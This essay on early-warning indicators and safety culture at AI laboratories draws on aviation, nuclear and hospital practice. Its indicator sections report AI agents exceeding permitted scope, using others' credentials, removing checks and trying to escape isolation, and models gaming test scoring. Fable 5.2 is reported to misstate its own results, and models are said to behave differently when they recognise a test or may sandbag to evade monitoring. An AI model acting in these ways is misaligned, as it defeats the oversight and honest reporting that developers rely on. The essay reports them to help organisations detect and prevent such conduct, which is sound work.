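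Developers' published safety frameworks rely on early-warning evaluations, which are tests meant to show that a model is approaching a dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its standard pairs a *key risk indicator*, which measures how dangerous the model may be, with a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach its own set level. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

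A recent case shows why this matters. When Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.2 could help with biological weapons, graders estimated that participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier one. The company concluded that the model had not crossed its next threshold. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but wanted to know what number would have changed it. If nobody has fixed that number beforehand, the limit can creep up with each new model, as it did with the shuttle's O-rings. (A level that triggers a check is also not the same as one that obliges someone to act, which needs stronger evidence.)

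### A short list for an AI developer

The levels below are starting points that a company should adjust once it has its own data.

| Sign | Harm it may precede | What to count | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the permitted scope | An agent breaks into someone else's systems | Attempts to use networks, accounts or files that the task did not include, per 10,000 runs | A count expected in under 1% of normal weeks, or any attempt that succeeds |
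| Tampering with a test's scoring | The company releases a model because of false results | Runs in which the model alters or gets around the scoring, per 1,000 | The same 1% rule, or any attempt to hide it |
| Recognising a test | The company trusts a clean result that would not hold in real use | The difference in behaviour when the model is told that it is in a test | A difference above 10 percentage points |
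| Research done without human help | Models change faster than people can check them | The share of research tasks in which no person reviewed the result | A rise of 5 points in a quarter |

The closest published figure on actions outside the permitted scope comes from Anthropic, whose monitor checks every action of its internal research and engineering agents before they carry it out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, which comes to over 21,000 that month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The blocked share leaves out whatever the monitor missed and includes harmless actions. If the share doubled, the agents might be behaving worse or the monitor might have improved. The company would have to run the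 old and new versions of the monitor on the same records to find out which.

OpenAI's audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were in their way and tried to leave an isolated environment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). OpenAI hasn't given rates for these actions, so another company can't use them as a baseline and will have to measure its own.

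There is no standard rate for tampering with scoring either, but one small experiment gives a rough idea. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with tighter safeguards, in a test environment containing a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, compared with 57% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Rates this high are more useful for comparing one model with the next than as an alarm, since nobody can investigate a third of all runs.

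The share of research done without human help is changing fastest. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Six months earlier, the figure was less than 1%. The company found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously, so the share is currently zero if "without human help" is read strictly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

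A statistical test doesn't help with a number that rises this steeply, because there is no normal level to compare it with. People have to agree in advance what they will do at 30% or 50%. Otherwise they will argue about it afterwards, as is already happening. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Citing this estimate, thezvi disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for autonomous research, although the estimate was for a different internal model.

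All four signs describe models, but many of the worst signs at Texas City were about the company. The list should include at least one sign about the organisation, and the best candidate is the share of high-risk tests that run without a working monitor. This share is easy to measure, should be zero, and would have been above zero at OpenAI before the breach.

### When a model recognises the test

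*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It belongs on the list mainly because it affects how far anyone can trust the other signs.

The published figures on models' awareness of being tested measure different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, tools for reading the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. That was up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI's researchers looked at what six models wrote in their reasoning. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases drawn from real use. The second range is also worrying, because a model that mistakes real work for a test may be less careful to avoid damage.

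Models may behave better or worse when they know they are being tested. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly moved (57% to 53%). But in OpenAI's test of whether models respect warnings, all six models did worse than in similar real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model guessed correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore the warning. OpenAI's researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models is a small sample.

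If both results hold up, a company can't correct its test scores by a fixed amount, because it doesn't know whether they are too good or too bad. A high rate of test awareness also isn't alarming by itself. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published how often Mythos 5.2 detected tests but little about how this changed its behaviour. The table therefore uses the difference between paired runs, which peralice measured by adding one sentence.

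This method can also mislead, because a model may already suspect a test in the runs where nobody mentions one, which would make the difference look small. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes in its own risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model could underperform on purpose to reduce the monitoring it faces. Wherever possible, a company should take its signs from real use, and it should give little weight to a good test result from a model whose behaviour changes a lot when it knows it is being tested.

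### How chosen signs fail

The easiest signs to choose are those from the last accident. Every AI developer now has reason to look for agents leaving each other messages, and should, but the next group of agents may coordinate in another way or not at all. Grabo valued evidence of how a country behaved in its last crisis above theory, but she warned that such evidence goes out of date and that each crisis brought developments that were on no list. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A partial remedy is to include, for each harm, at least one route to it that nobody has yet seen an agent take.

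People can also learn to satisfy a measure without doing the work properly. The Texas City refinery tracked the share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible said it had fallen since the measure was removed from the bonus formula in 2003. This does not show that safety measures should count towards bonuses, because some of the tasks counted in the 95% may have been completed only on paper. Consultants found a "check the box" habit at the refinery. It seems safer to avoid tying pay to the most important signs and to have someone inspect a sample of the work behind a good figure.

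A model can also behave well on most tests and still cheat on others. On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most environments and looked "almost unbelievably honest", but it cheated on an ordinary programming task that had a real flaw in its scoring. At first peralice thought some of the cases marked as cheating were grading errors, because the model's explanations sounded reasonable. Looking more closely, peralice found that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. A developer that trains a model on the environments that supply its indicators should expect the indicators to improve whether or not the model does, so it should keep some environments out of training.

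Some dangers have no useful warning sign. A thief with a valid password could copy a model in a single transfer, and a new model may have an ability that earlier ones showed no sign of. The company should write "no known sign" next to such a harm, because otherwise a dashboard with no alerts will seem to show that the danger is absent. It then has to rely on protections that work without any warning, such as strict limits on who can access the model.

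The last step is retiring signs. A reasonable basis for dropping a sign is that it has set off several checks and no result, good or bad, would have changed what anyone did. A long absence is not a good reason, because a sign that precedes a rare disaster may not appear for years. Even the first test can lead an organisation to drop a useful sign. BP recorded the rising number of leaks at Texas City but did not act on it, so a strict reviewer might have dropped the count as useless. Before retiring a sign, its owner should ask whether it did not affect decisions because it was uninformative or because managers ignored it.

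## Habits that make an organisation listen

A list of warning signs can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. How quickly people notice other dangers, and how they respond, depends a good deal on their organisation's *safety culture*, its shared habits and expectations for dealing with danger and bad news.

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying why aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant had so few accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations*, meaning organisations that have fewer accidents than the hazards of their work would suggest. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe of the University of Michigan later condensed this research into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

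### The five principles in practice

Weick and Sutcliffe call the first principle *preoccupation with failure*. Before flights begin, the crew of an aircraft carrier walks the length of the deck in a line, looking for loose bolts and scraps that a jet engine could suck in, whether or not anyone has reported debris. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary adapted from the book, reports that the head of paediatric critical care at Loma Linda children's hospital in California described the aim as "to constantly entertain the thought that we have missed something".

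An AI laboratory could have someone read a small daily sample of agent transcripts that no monitor has flagged. If one transcript in 1,000 contains something the monitors missed, a person who reads 20 a day will find one only about every 50 days, so it makes sense to take most of the sample from the riskiest tests.

*Reluctance to simplify* partly means distrusting diagrams. In *Sense and Reliability*, a 2003 interview, Weick told Coutu that nuclear workers who have to shut down an air supply system don't rely on the plant's blueprints. They check the system itself for valves and pipes that someone has added since. Similarly, before a risky evaluation, a laboratory can have an engineer work from inside the test environment and try to reach everything it is supposed to be cut off from. Explanations can be too simple as well. In the 1970s, staff at Ford's recall office knew that the Pinto sometimes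 caught fire in low-speed collisions, but saw no need for a recall because they couldn't find a "traceable cause". A laboratory can ask staff to write down what they saw before they give it a category such as "security issue".

The third principle, *sensitivity to operations*, means that managers know what is happening where the work gets done. Many hospitals hold a short safety meeting each morning, where every department tells senior managers what went wrong in the past day and what might go wrong in the next. In a laboratory, the people running evaluations could spend ten minutes each day discussing what agents did unexpectedly, which monitors were off and what had been restarted. A meeting like this would have given OpenAI's staff a chance to pool what they knew before the breach.

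*Commitment to resilience* means preparing to cope with failures that nobody predicted. Nuclear operators rehearse emergencies in a full-size replica of their control room. Some technology companies practise "chaos engineering", which *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes as injecting failures into a live system to test whether it recovers. A laboratory could practise cutting off every agent in an evaluation and measure how long it takes.

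Weick thinks having a response ready also changes what people can see. By his account, American paediatricians and radiologists would not consider that parents might be injuring their children, because they had no idea what to do about it. That changed in the 1960s, when doctors in Boulder, Colorado, added social workers to their teams. Some of Columbia's managers did not get pictures of the wing for a similar reason. If pausing an evaluation is slow and expensive, a laboratory's staff will be tempted to find an innocent explanation for the alert.

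The last principle is *deference to expertise*. On an aircraft carrier, rank matters most in quiet periods, but when aircraft are taking off and landing, decisions pass to whoever knows the job, however junior. If a laboratory needs to know whether agents could get out through a shared service, it should ask the engineer who maintains that service, even if a more senior person is in the room. It helps to list such people's names and phone numbers in advance. The expertise also has to match the problem. Columbia's managers were reassured by a respected specialist in the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the foam had hit a panel made of a different material.

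All five principles concern attention and skill, so a company could follow them and still launch a dangerous product. The essay *High reliability organizations* notes that Weick and Sutcliffe give little prominence to two conditions that other writers consider essential: top managers must make safety a high priority, even though it competes with profit, and a safety executive must have real power outside the production hierarchy.

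### Why near misses reassure people

These habits take effort because people tend to learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Some read that the manager's mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed.

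In another experiment, participants steered a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on. A severe sandstorm was 95% likely, and such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving carried a risk of about 38%. Dillon and Tinsley told only one group about past near misses, in which the rover had come through storms undamaged. In a 2011 Harvard Business Review article with Peter Madsen, they reported that about three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

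Some of this difference could be sensible. Suppose a participant doubts the 40% figure and thinks 10% is equally likely to be correct. Before any storms, that participant should put the risk from a storm at 25%. If the rover then survives three storms, the lower figure becomes more plausible, and the estimate should fall to about 17%. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this was not the main explanation. People felt safer after a near miss even when they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability. Staff may therefore give a manager the right probability and still take the risk.

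Expertise does not seem to protect people much from the false sense of security that a near miss can create. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports on a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which members of the public and professional risk experts decided how much flood insurance to buy. In both groups, those who had escaped a flood by luck bought less, and some bought none. The same pattern appeared when they decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane.

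Most of these results come from one small group of researchers and from hypothetical choices. Working independently of that group, Kirshner ran four studies, reported in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (2021). He links the risky choices to neglect of base rates, since people give too much weight to the case in front of them.

How people describe a near miss affects how they respond to later danger. A study quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants who heard about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who had heard nothing.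 A near miss with obvious bad consequences did not have this effect.

A good incident record states how far the agent got, what it could have done next and what stopped it, especially if it stopped only because the task ended. "An agent reached the internet, no harm done" is a poor record because it omits these details. It also seems wise to get a second opinion from someone who did not witness the earlier escapes.

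Madsen and his colleagues studied NASA's records and found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over other goals such as efficiency, and when the project seemed more significant, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The second finding is a concern for AI companies, because their riskiest work may include routine evaluations that nobody finds important.

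### What happens to the messenger

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information. *The case for change*, a paper on aviation workers, summarises the types as *pathological* organisations, which hide information, *bureaucratic* ones, which restrain it, and *generative* ones, which value it. According to Westrum, pathological organisations also "shoot" messengers who bring bad news, while bureaucratic ones neglect them and generative ones train them.

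Suppose a tester tells a manager that an evaluation is running without a monitor.

| Type | What happens to the tester | What happens to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Pathological** | The manager asks who authorised the tester to look, and leaves the tester out of the next project | It continues, and fewer people know about it |
| **Bureaucratic** | The manager thanks the tester and forwards the message to the department responsible | It continues until that department gets round to it |
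| **Generative** | The manager asks how the tester found out, and gets the tester to show others how to check | Someone looks that day and searches for other evaluations with the same fault |

A story about the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun illustrates the generative type. After a Redstone missile went out of control in a test, an engineer admitted that he might have accidentally caused a short circuit. Von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne. The engineer turned out to be right, and his admission saved an expensive redesign. Weick told Coutu in an interview that one story like this is enough to make other people risk speaking up.

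An organisation that doesn't punish people for raising warnings can still alter the warnings themselves. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a test that showed rising interest rates would hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. Kroll and colleagues use the case as an example of a "no bad news" culture. An AI developer that redesigns an evaluation after every worrying result could hide a danger in the same way, even if nobody intended to.

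Westrum's types are more useful for describing an exchange than for labelling a whole company. The two OpenAI employees who complained about missing monitors got an answer about the release schedule, which looks like neglect, but one exchange is little evidence of how other managers there behave. A leader who wants to know how the company usually treats unwelcome news could find out what happened to the last ten pieces of it and to the people who brought them.

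### Does a good safety culture prevent accidents?

Researchers usually measure *safety climate*, which is how seriously staff say in surveys that their workplace takes safety. In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues combined many earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that, of the factors they examined, a work group's shared safety climate was the most strongly associated with accidents and injuries. In another meta-analysis a year later, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found correlations of about −0.2 to −0.3 between an organisation's safety climate and its injuries. A better climate went with fewer injuries, but a correlation of that size accounts for less than a tenth of the variation.

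It is also unclear whether a poor safety climate causes injuries or the reverse. Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted injuries. This makes sense, because people who have just seen a colleague get hurt will give their employer a worse score. Many studies also ask the same workers about both the climate and their own injuries, so a gloomy mood could affect both answers. Another bias works in the opposite direction, because staff who trust their managers report more of what goes wrong, which can make the better workplace look more dangerous in the records.

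These studies are hard to apply to an AI company mainly because they count ordinary injuries, which did not indicate the risk of an explosion at Texas City.

Hospitals have deliberately tried to adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations, which should be a better test. Stephen Muething and colleagues reported in 2012 that during one of the most successful programmes, at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, serious safety events fell by two-thirds, from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days (adjusted for outpatient work). These events were much closer to disasters than minor worker injuries such as a sprained wrist.

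But there was no comparison hospital. Hospitals tend to start such programmes after a bad period, and their figures may then improve anyway. Staff also had to judge which events counted as serious, and the programme combined so many changes that nobody can tell which ones worked. A review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (Veazie and colleagues, 2019) found that programmes lasting at least two years were associated with a better safety culture and fewer serious events. It still rated the evidence as weak, because each programme had only one before-and-after study.

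The older research on aircraft carriers and nuclear plants has a different flaw. Researchers chose these organisations because they had few accidents, then looked for what they had in common. Without a similar study of organisations that had many accidents, nobody can tell whether those organisations had the same habits and had accidents anyway. An AI developer that copies the habits of an aircraft carrier is relying on this evidence.

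A single developer also could not tell from its own record whether the five principles work. Suppose a company suffers a serious breach every two years on average, or about five in ten years. It adopts the principles and has only two breaches in the next decade. Even if the principles had no effect, there would be about a 12% chance of two or fewer breaches. The company will have to judge its habits by things it can measure more often, such as how quickly staff notice a fault planted in a drill.

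Good habits probably reduce common harms. They may also reduce disasters, but nobody has measured by how much. This is enough evidence to justify a ten-minute daily meeting, but it doesn't justify running a dangerous experiment on the grounds that the people running it are careful.

### Perrow and Sagan

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some systems would have disasters however good their culture was. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classed systems by two properties. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to intervene. Perrow thought a system with both properties would sooner or later have several small failures that combine into a large one. He wrote of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that "the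 system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*).

Perrow doubted that an organisation could both leave people on the spot free to improvise and have them follow central instructions exactly. He argued that complex systems need improvisation because no manual covers every combination of faults, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control because there is no time for debate. The carrier researchers replied that they had watched crews do both, with authority moving down to the deck at busy times and back up afterwards.

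The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses in the archives, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war should have made this a good case for the optimists. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer drove out and signalled to them to stop.

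The danger in this case came from an alarm system installed to make the base safer. Sagan argued that backups and safeguards add complexity and can encourage people to take more risks. The same applies to AI developers that add one monitor after another, since each monitor may have credentials that agents can get hold of, as they did at OpenAI. Sagan also found that military organisations learned little from their near misses, because those involved had reasons to keep quiet about them.

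Defenders of high-reliability organisations can answer that they never promised zero accidents. In a passage quoted in the same essay, Sagan himself describes their view as the "plausible belief" that a well-designed organisation can make up for human frailties. Perrow's theory is also hard to test. It gives no accident rate, so a decade without an accident does not refute it, and any accident seems to confirm it. The engineer Nancy Leveson accepts much of Perrow's description of these accidents but is more confident that better engineering and organisation can prevent them.

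Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, are still a useful guide to design because a laboratory can change them. Agents that share a service can interact in ways nobody planned, so giving each agent its own isolated copy makes the system less complex. An evaluation is less tightly coupled than a reactor or an aircraft, because a laboratory can stop it for a day without hurting anyone. The laboratory gives up this advantage when it lets agents act for hours without a pause or ties the evaluation to a launch date. It loses the advantage completely once someone has copied a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copy.

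### Why nobody can install a culture

Kroll and colleagues are sympathetic to high-reliability organisations but wary of companies that want to buy the same reliability. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn against treating culture as an operating system that engineers can install. A culture makes it acceptable for a junior engineer to object, but whether the objection changes anything depends on authority and incentives. They think it matters most whether the organisation has agreed beforehand that a given concern will settle the decision, or argues about it afresh each time.

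One of their examples is the official critic. Experiments tend to find that a devil's advocate has little effect when the dissent is not authentic or the rest of the team regards it as a formality. A critic without independence, information or influence may just make a decision look well examined. They are more hopeful about the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. Everyone has to contribute, so people can voice real doubts without seeming disloyal. But if the launch date stays the same whatever the list contains, the team will soon stop taking the exercise seriously.

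The example they find most encouraging comes from large computing services. Engineers and managers agree on an *error budget*, the amount of failure they will tolerate in a given period. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the team delays new features. Managers can often overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The budget works because leaders agreed to accept delays before they knew which launch would be affected.

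An AI developer can't copy this directly, because no agent escape is acceptable. But it could set a budget for a precursor to escape, such as the hours that high-risk tests run without a working monitor, and postpone new tests once that budget is used up.

The habits in this section come mostly from operations that people understand well. An aircraft carrier crew has seen thousands of landings and knows what a normal one looks like. A laboratory testing a new model may not know what is normal, and its experts may never have been proved right or wrong about anything similar. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not too new for old lessons to apply, and computing services show that good habits can survive constant change. But those services break down often enough for their engineers to learn from the failures, and nobody can learn about rare disasters that way.

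Some of the principles therefore transfer to AI better than others. Deference to expertise transfers least well, because there may be no real experts yet. Reluctance to simplify may suit new systems even better than old ones. According to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor worked out every way it could fail, and this is even more obviously true of a new AI model.

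Sensitivity to operations needs some adaptation because a real warning can look like a successful test, as may have happened at OpenAI on June 27. Before each evaluation, the team could briefly write down what it expects the agents to do, which systems they should touch and what would be surprising. Whoever is on duty when an alert arrives can then compare it with these notes, even if nobody has run the model before.

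## Getting people to report what they see

A tester who notices something odd still has to tell someone, and people often decide not to. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of looking like a troublemaker or complainer (30%). Nearly as many worried about damaging a relationship. A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer expected punishment. Forty interviews can't establish how common silence is, but they suggest that a company could ban retaliation and still leave most of the reasons for silence in place.

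A promise of protection may reassure people who are afraid to report, but it won't persuade someone who thinks reporting is futile because their last three reports got no reply. The OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about missing monitors had evidently overcome any fear, but the answer they got gave them little reason to write again.

A serious problem can go unreported even when several people see it, though managers sometimes assume that somebody will mention it. If five people see a fault and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.8⁵). But people on the same team usually share a manager and a deadline, so whatever keeps one of them quiet tends to keep the others quiet too. Each may also think that somebody else has already reported it.

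### When more reports are good news

For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied eight nursing units in two hospitals. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer medication errors, but units whose nurses thought highly of their manager and their teamwork tended to have more detected errors. The rates ranged from about 2 to about 24 per 1,000 patient-days. Edmondson suspected that these nurses were simply more willing to admit mistakes. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates then visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff talked about errors. His ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors.

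The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had actually made. Still, it gives managers a good reason not to treat a low number of reports as an achievement.

Suppose staff at a laboratory leave a monitor off 40 times a month and report 10% of these lapses, so managers receive four reports. A year later, there are 30 lapses a month and staff report 30% of them, so managers receive nine. Reports have more than doubled, although lapses have fallen by a quarter. If a manager wants fewer reports, staff will probably stop reporting lapses.

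A second source of information can show which kind of rise it is. Suppose automatic logs pick up 20 of that month's lapses, and staff had reported six of them. Staff are then reporting about 30% of lapses, so nine reports imply about 30 lapses in all (9 ÷ 0.3). Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many were caught both times. The method assumes that the logs and the staff detect lapses independently. If both mostly catch the obvious ones, the true total is higher.

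### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by asking pilots to report such incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA still pays for, now takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

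The FAA encourages pilots to report by waiving some penalties. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence, nor does it cover pilots with another violation on record from the previous five years. Reporters know in advance that NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

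At least two analysts read each report, looking first for hazards that need immediate attention. They may phone the reporter with questions while they still have the name. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof for the FAA, and removes identifying details from its own records. The public database leaves out airline names and gives only the month and a six-hour block of the day. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity in more than two million reports.

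NASA shares its findings with the people who send in reports. It alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards they can fix, and publishes a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, that retells incidents in the reporters' own words. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year. It warns against using them to estimate how common a problem is, because people report some kinds of incident much more readily than others, and the waiver gives people who have broken a rule an extra reason to report.

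An AI company could copy much of this, starting by sending reports to someone who has no say over the reporter's pay or promotion. Hiding the reporter's identity would be harder. Any of thousands of pilots could have reported a confusing runway sign, but only four people may know about a fault in a particular evaluation, so a manager could guess who reported it even with the name removed.

### What to forgive

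The FAA's exclusions reflect an idea that the psychologist James Reason called *just culture*, in which people can admit honest mistakes without punishment but still answer for reckless acts. An organisation that punishes every error will hear about few of them, while one that forgives everything loses the trust of careful staff. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, later divided unsafe acts into three kinds, each with its own response. They might look like this at an AI laboratory:

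| What an engineer did | Kind of act | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Left a network connection open by mistake while setting up a test | Human error | No penalty, and a change to the setup so that the mistake is harder to make |
| Switched off a slow monitor to finish on time, as colleagues often do | Risky shortcut | Coaching, and a faster monitor |
| Switched off the monitor knowing that agents had escaped the day before, then hid it | Recklessness | Discipline |

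Reason recommended a *substitution test* for doubtful cases: would a colleague with similar training have done the same thing in the same circumstances? If so, punishing one person won't help much. To avoid hindsight bias, the test should use only what the engineer knew at the time.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects that the categories matter less than who applies them. Distinguishing a shortcut from recklessness takes judgement, and a manager who set an impossible deadline has an interest in calling the result reckless. It seems sensible to give the decision to someone outside the engineer's chain of command, and to publish a few worked examples before anyone needs them.

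### When an expert thinks the decision is wrong

Just culture does little for an employee who thinks the organisation itself is making a mistake. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, has a procedure called *differing professional opinions*. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position describes the position in writing and explains why they think it is wrong and what could happen as a result. A senior manager appoints a panel of people who took no part in the original decision, and the employee can propose one of them. The panel reports its findings, the manager gives a written decision, and the employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. The agency's rules forbid retaliation, and the employee can ask the agency to publish the file.

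Michael Peck, who had been the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could survive an earthquake on nearby faults that geologists had recently reassessed. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed.

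Peck did not get the outcome he wanted, but he got written reasons from people who had not made the decision he was challenging, and outsiders can read them. This is a good way to address the worry that reporting is futile. The process is much too slow for a company that launches a new model every few months, but the slow parts aren't essential. An AI laboratory could ask for a one-page statement, give two uninvolved experts three days to review it, and require a written decision before the launch.

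### Designing a channel

Named reports are easier to test because someone can ask the reporter follow-up questions. Anonymous channels bring in people who would otherwise say nothing, but a tip may be useless if nobody can ask the sender about it. Software can partly solve this by giving the reporter a code for exchanging messages without revealing a name. NASA's compromise, in which only a trusted recipient knows the reporter's name, is probably the best default, but a fully anonymous channel should stay open for people who don't trust the recipient.

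Somebody inside the company can open the logs and stop a test the same afternoon, which an outside body can't do. But an outside body doesn't depend on the company's revenue, and if it receives reports from several developers, it may spot a pattern that none of them could see. For example, only United had the warning that TWA's pilots needed. An urgent report should therefore go inside first, as long as the reporter can go outside at any time without asking permission.

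A line manager usually understands the problem and can act on it at once, but may also be responsible for the launch date. Directors have more authority and less reason to protect one launch, but they meet only a few times a year and rarely have the technical knowledge to judge a report. Companies need someone in between, but in the review of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. A warning cadre could receive the reports, and a named director could get a copy of any that concern a senior executive.

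Each report should have a deadline for a reply, because without one a busy recipient can let it lapse without deciding to. For a test that is still running, an hour is a reasonable limit for a first response, and two working days for an account of what someone checked and found. If the deadline passes, the report should go automatically to the next person up. The reply matters even when the report was wrong, because an employee who learns why a worry was unfounded will send a better report next time.

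### What AI developers offer

The companies' reporting channels grew partly out of a scandal. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

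OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* later that year. Staff can report concerns to a manager, the legal or personnel departments, or a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The policy bars retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies.

Anthropic tied its reporting channel to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Under the 2024 version, staff could anonymously report a possible breach of the policy to the executive in charge of it, and reports about that executive would go to the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and not to keep such terms secret. These promises go further than a hotline because they also protect people who have given up on using it. The channel is narrow, though, because an AI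 agent may do something alarming without putting the company in breach of the policy.

Google and Meta rely mainly on the general reporting channels in their codes of conduct, which also cover matters such as harassment and bribery. Staff can report anonymously, and both companies forbid retaliation. Google's code also covers Google DeepMind's researchers. A general hotline suits a complaint about a colleague's expenses, but the person who answers it may not know what a sandbox escape is or whom to alert urgently. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI, among the companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy.

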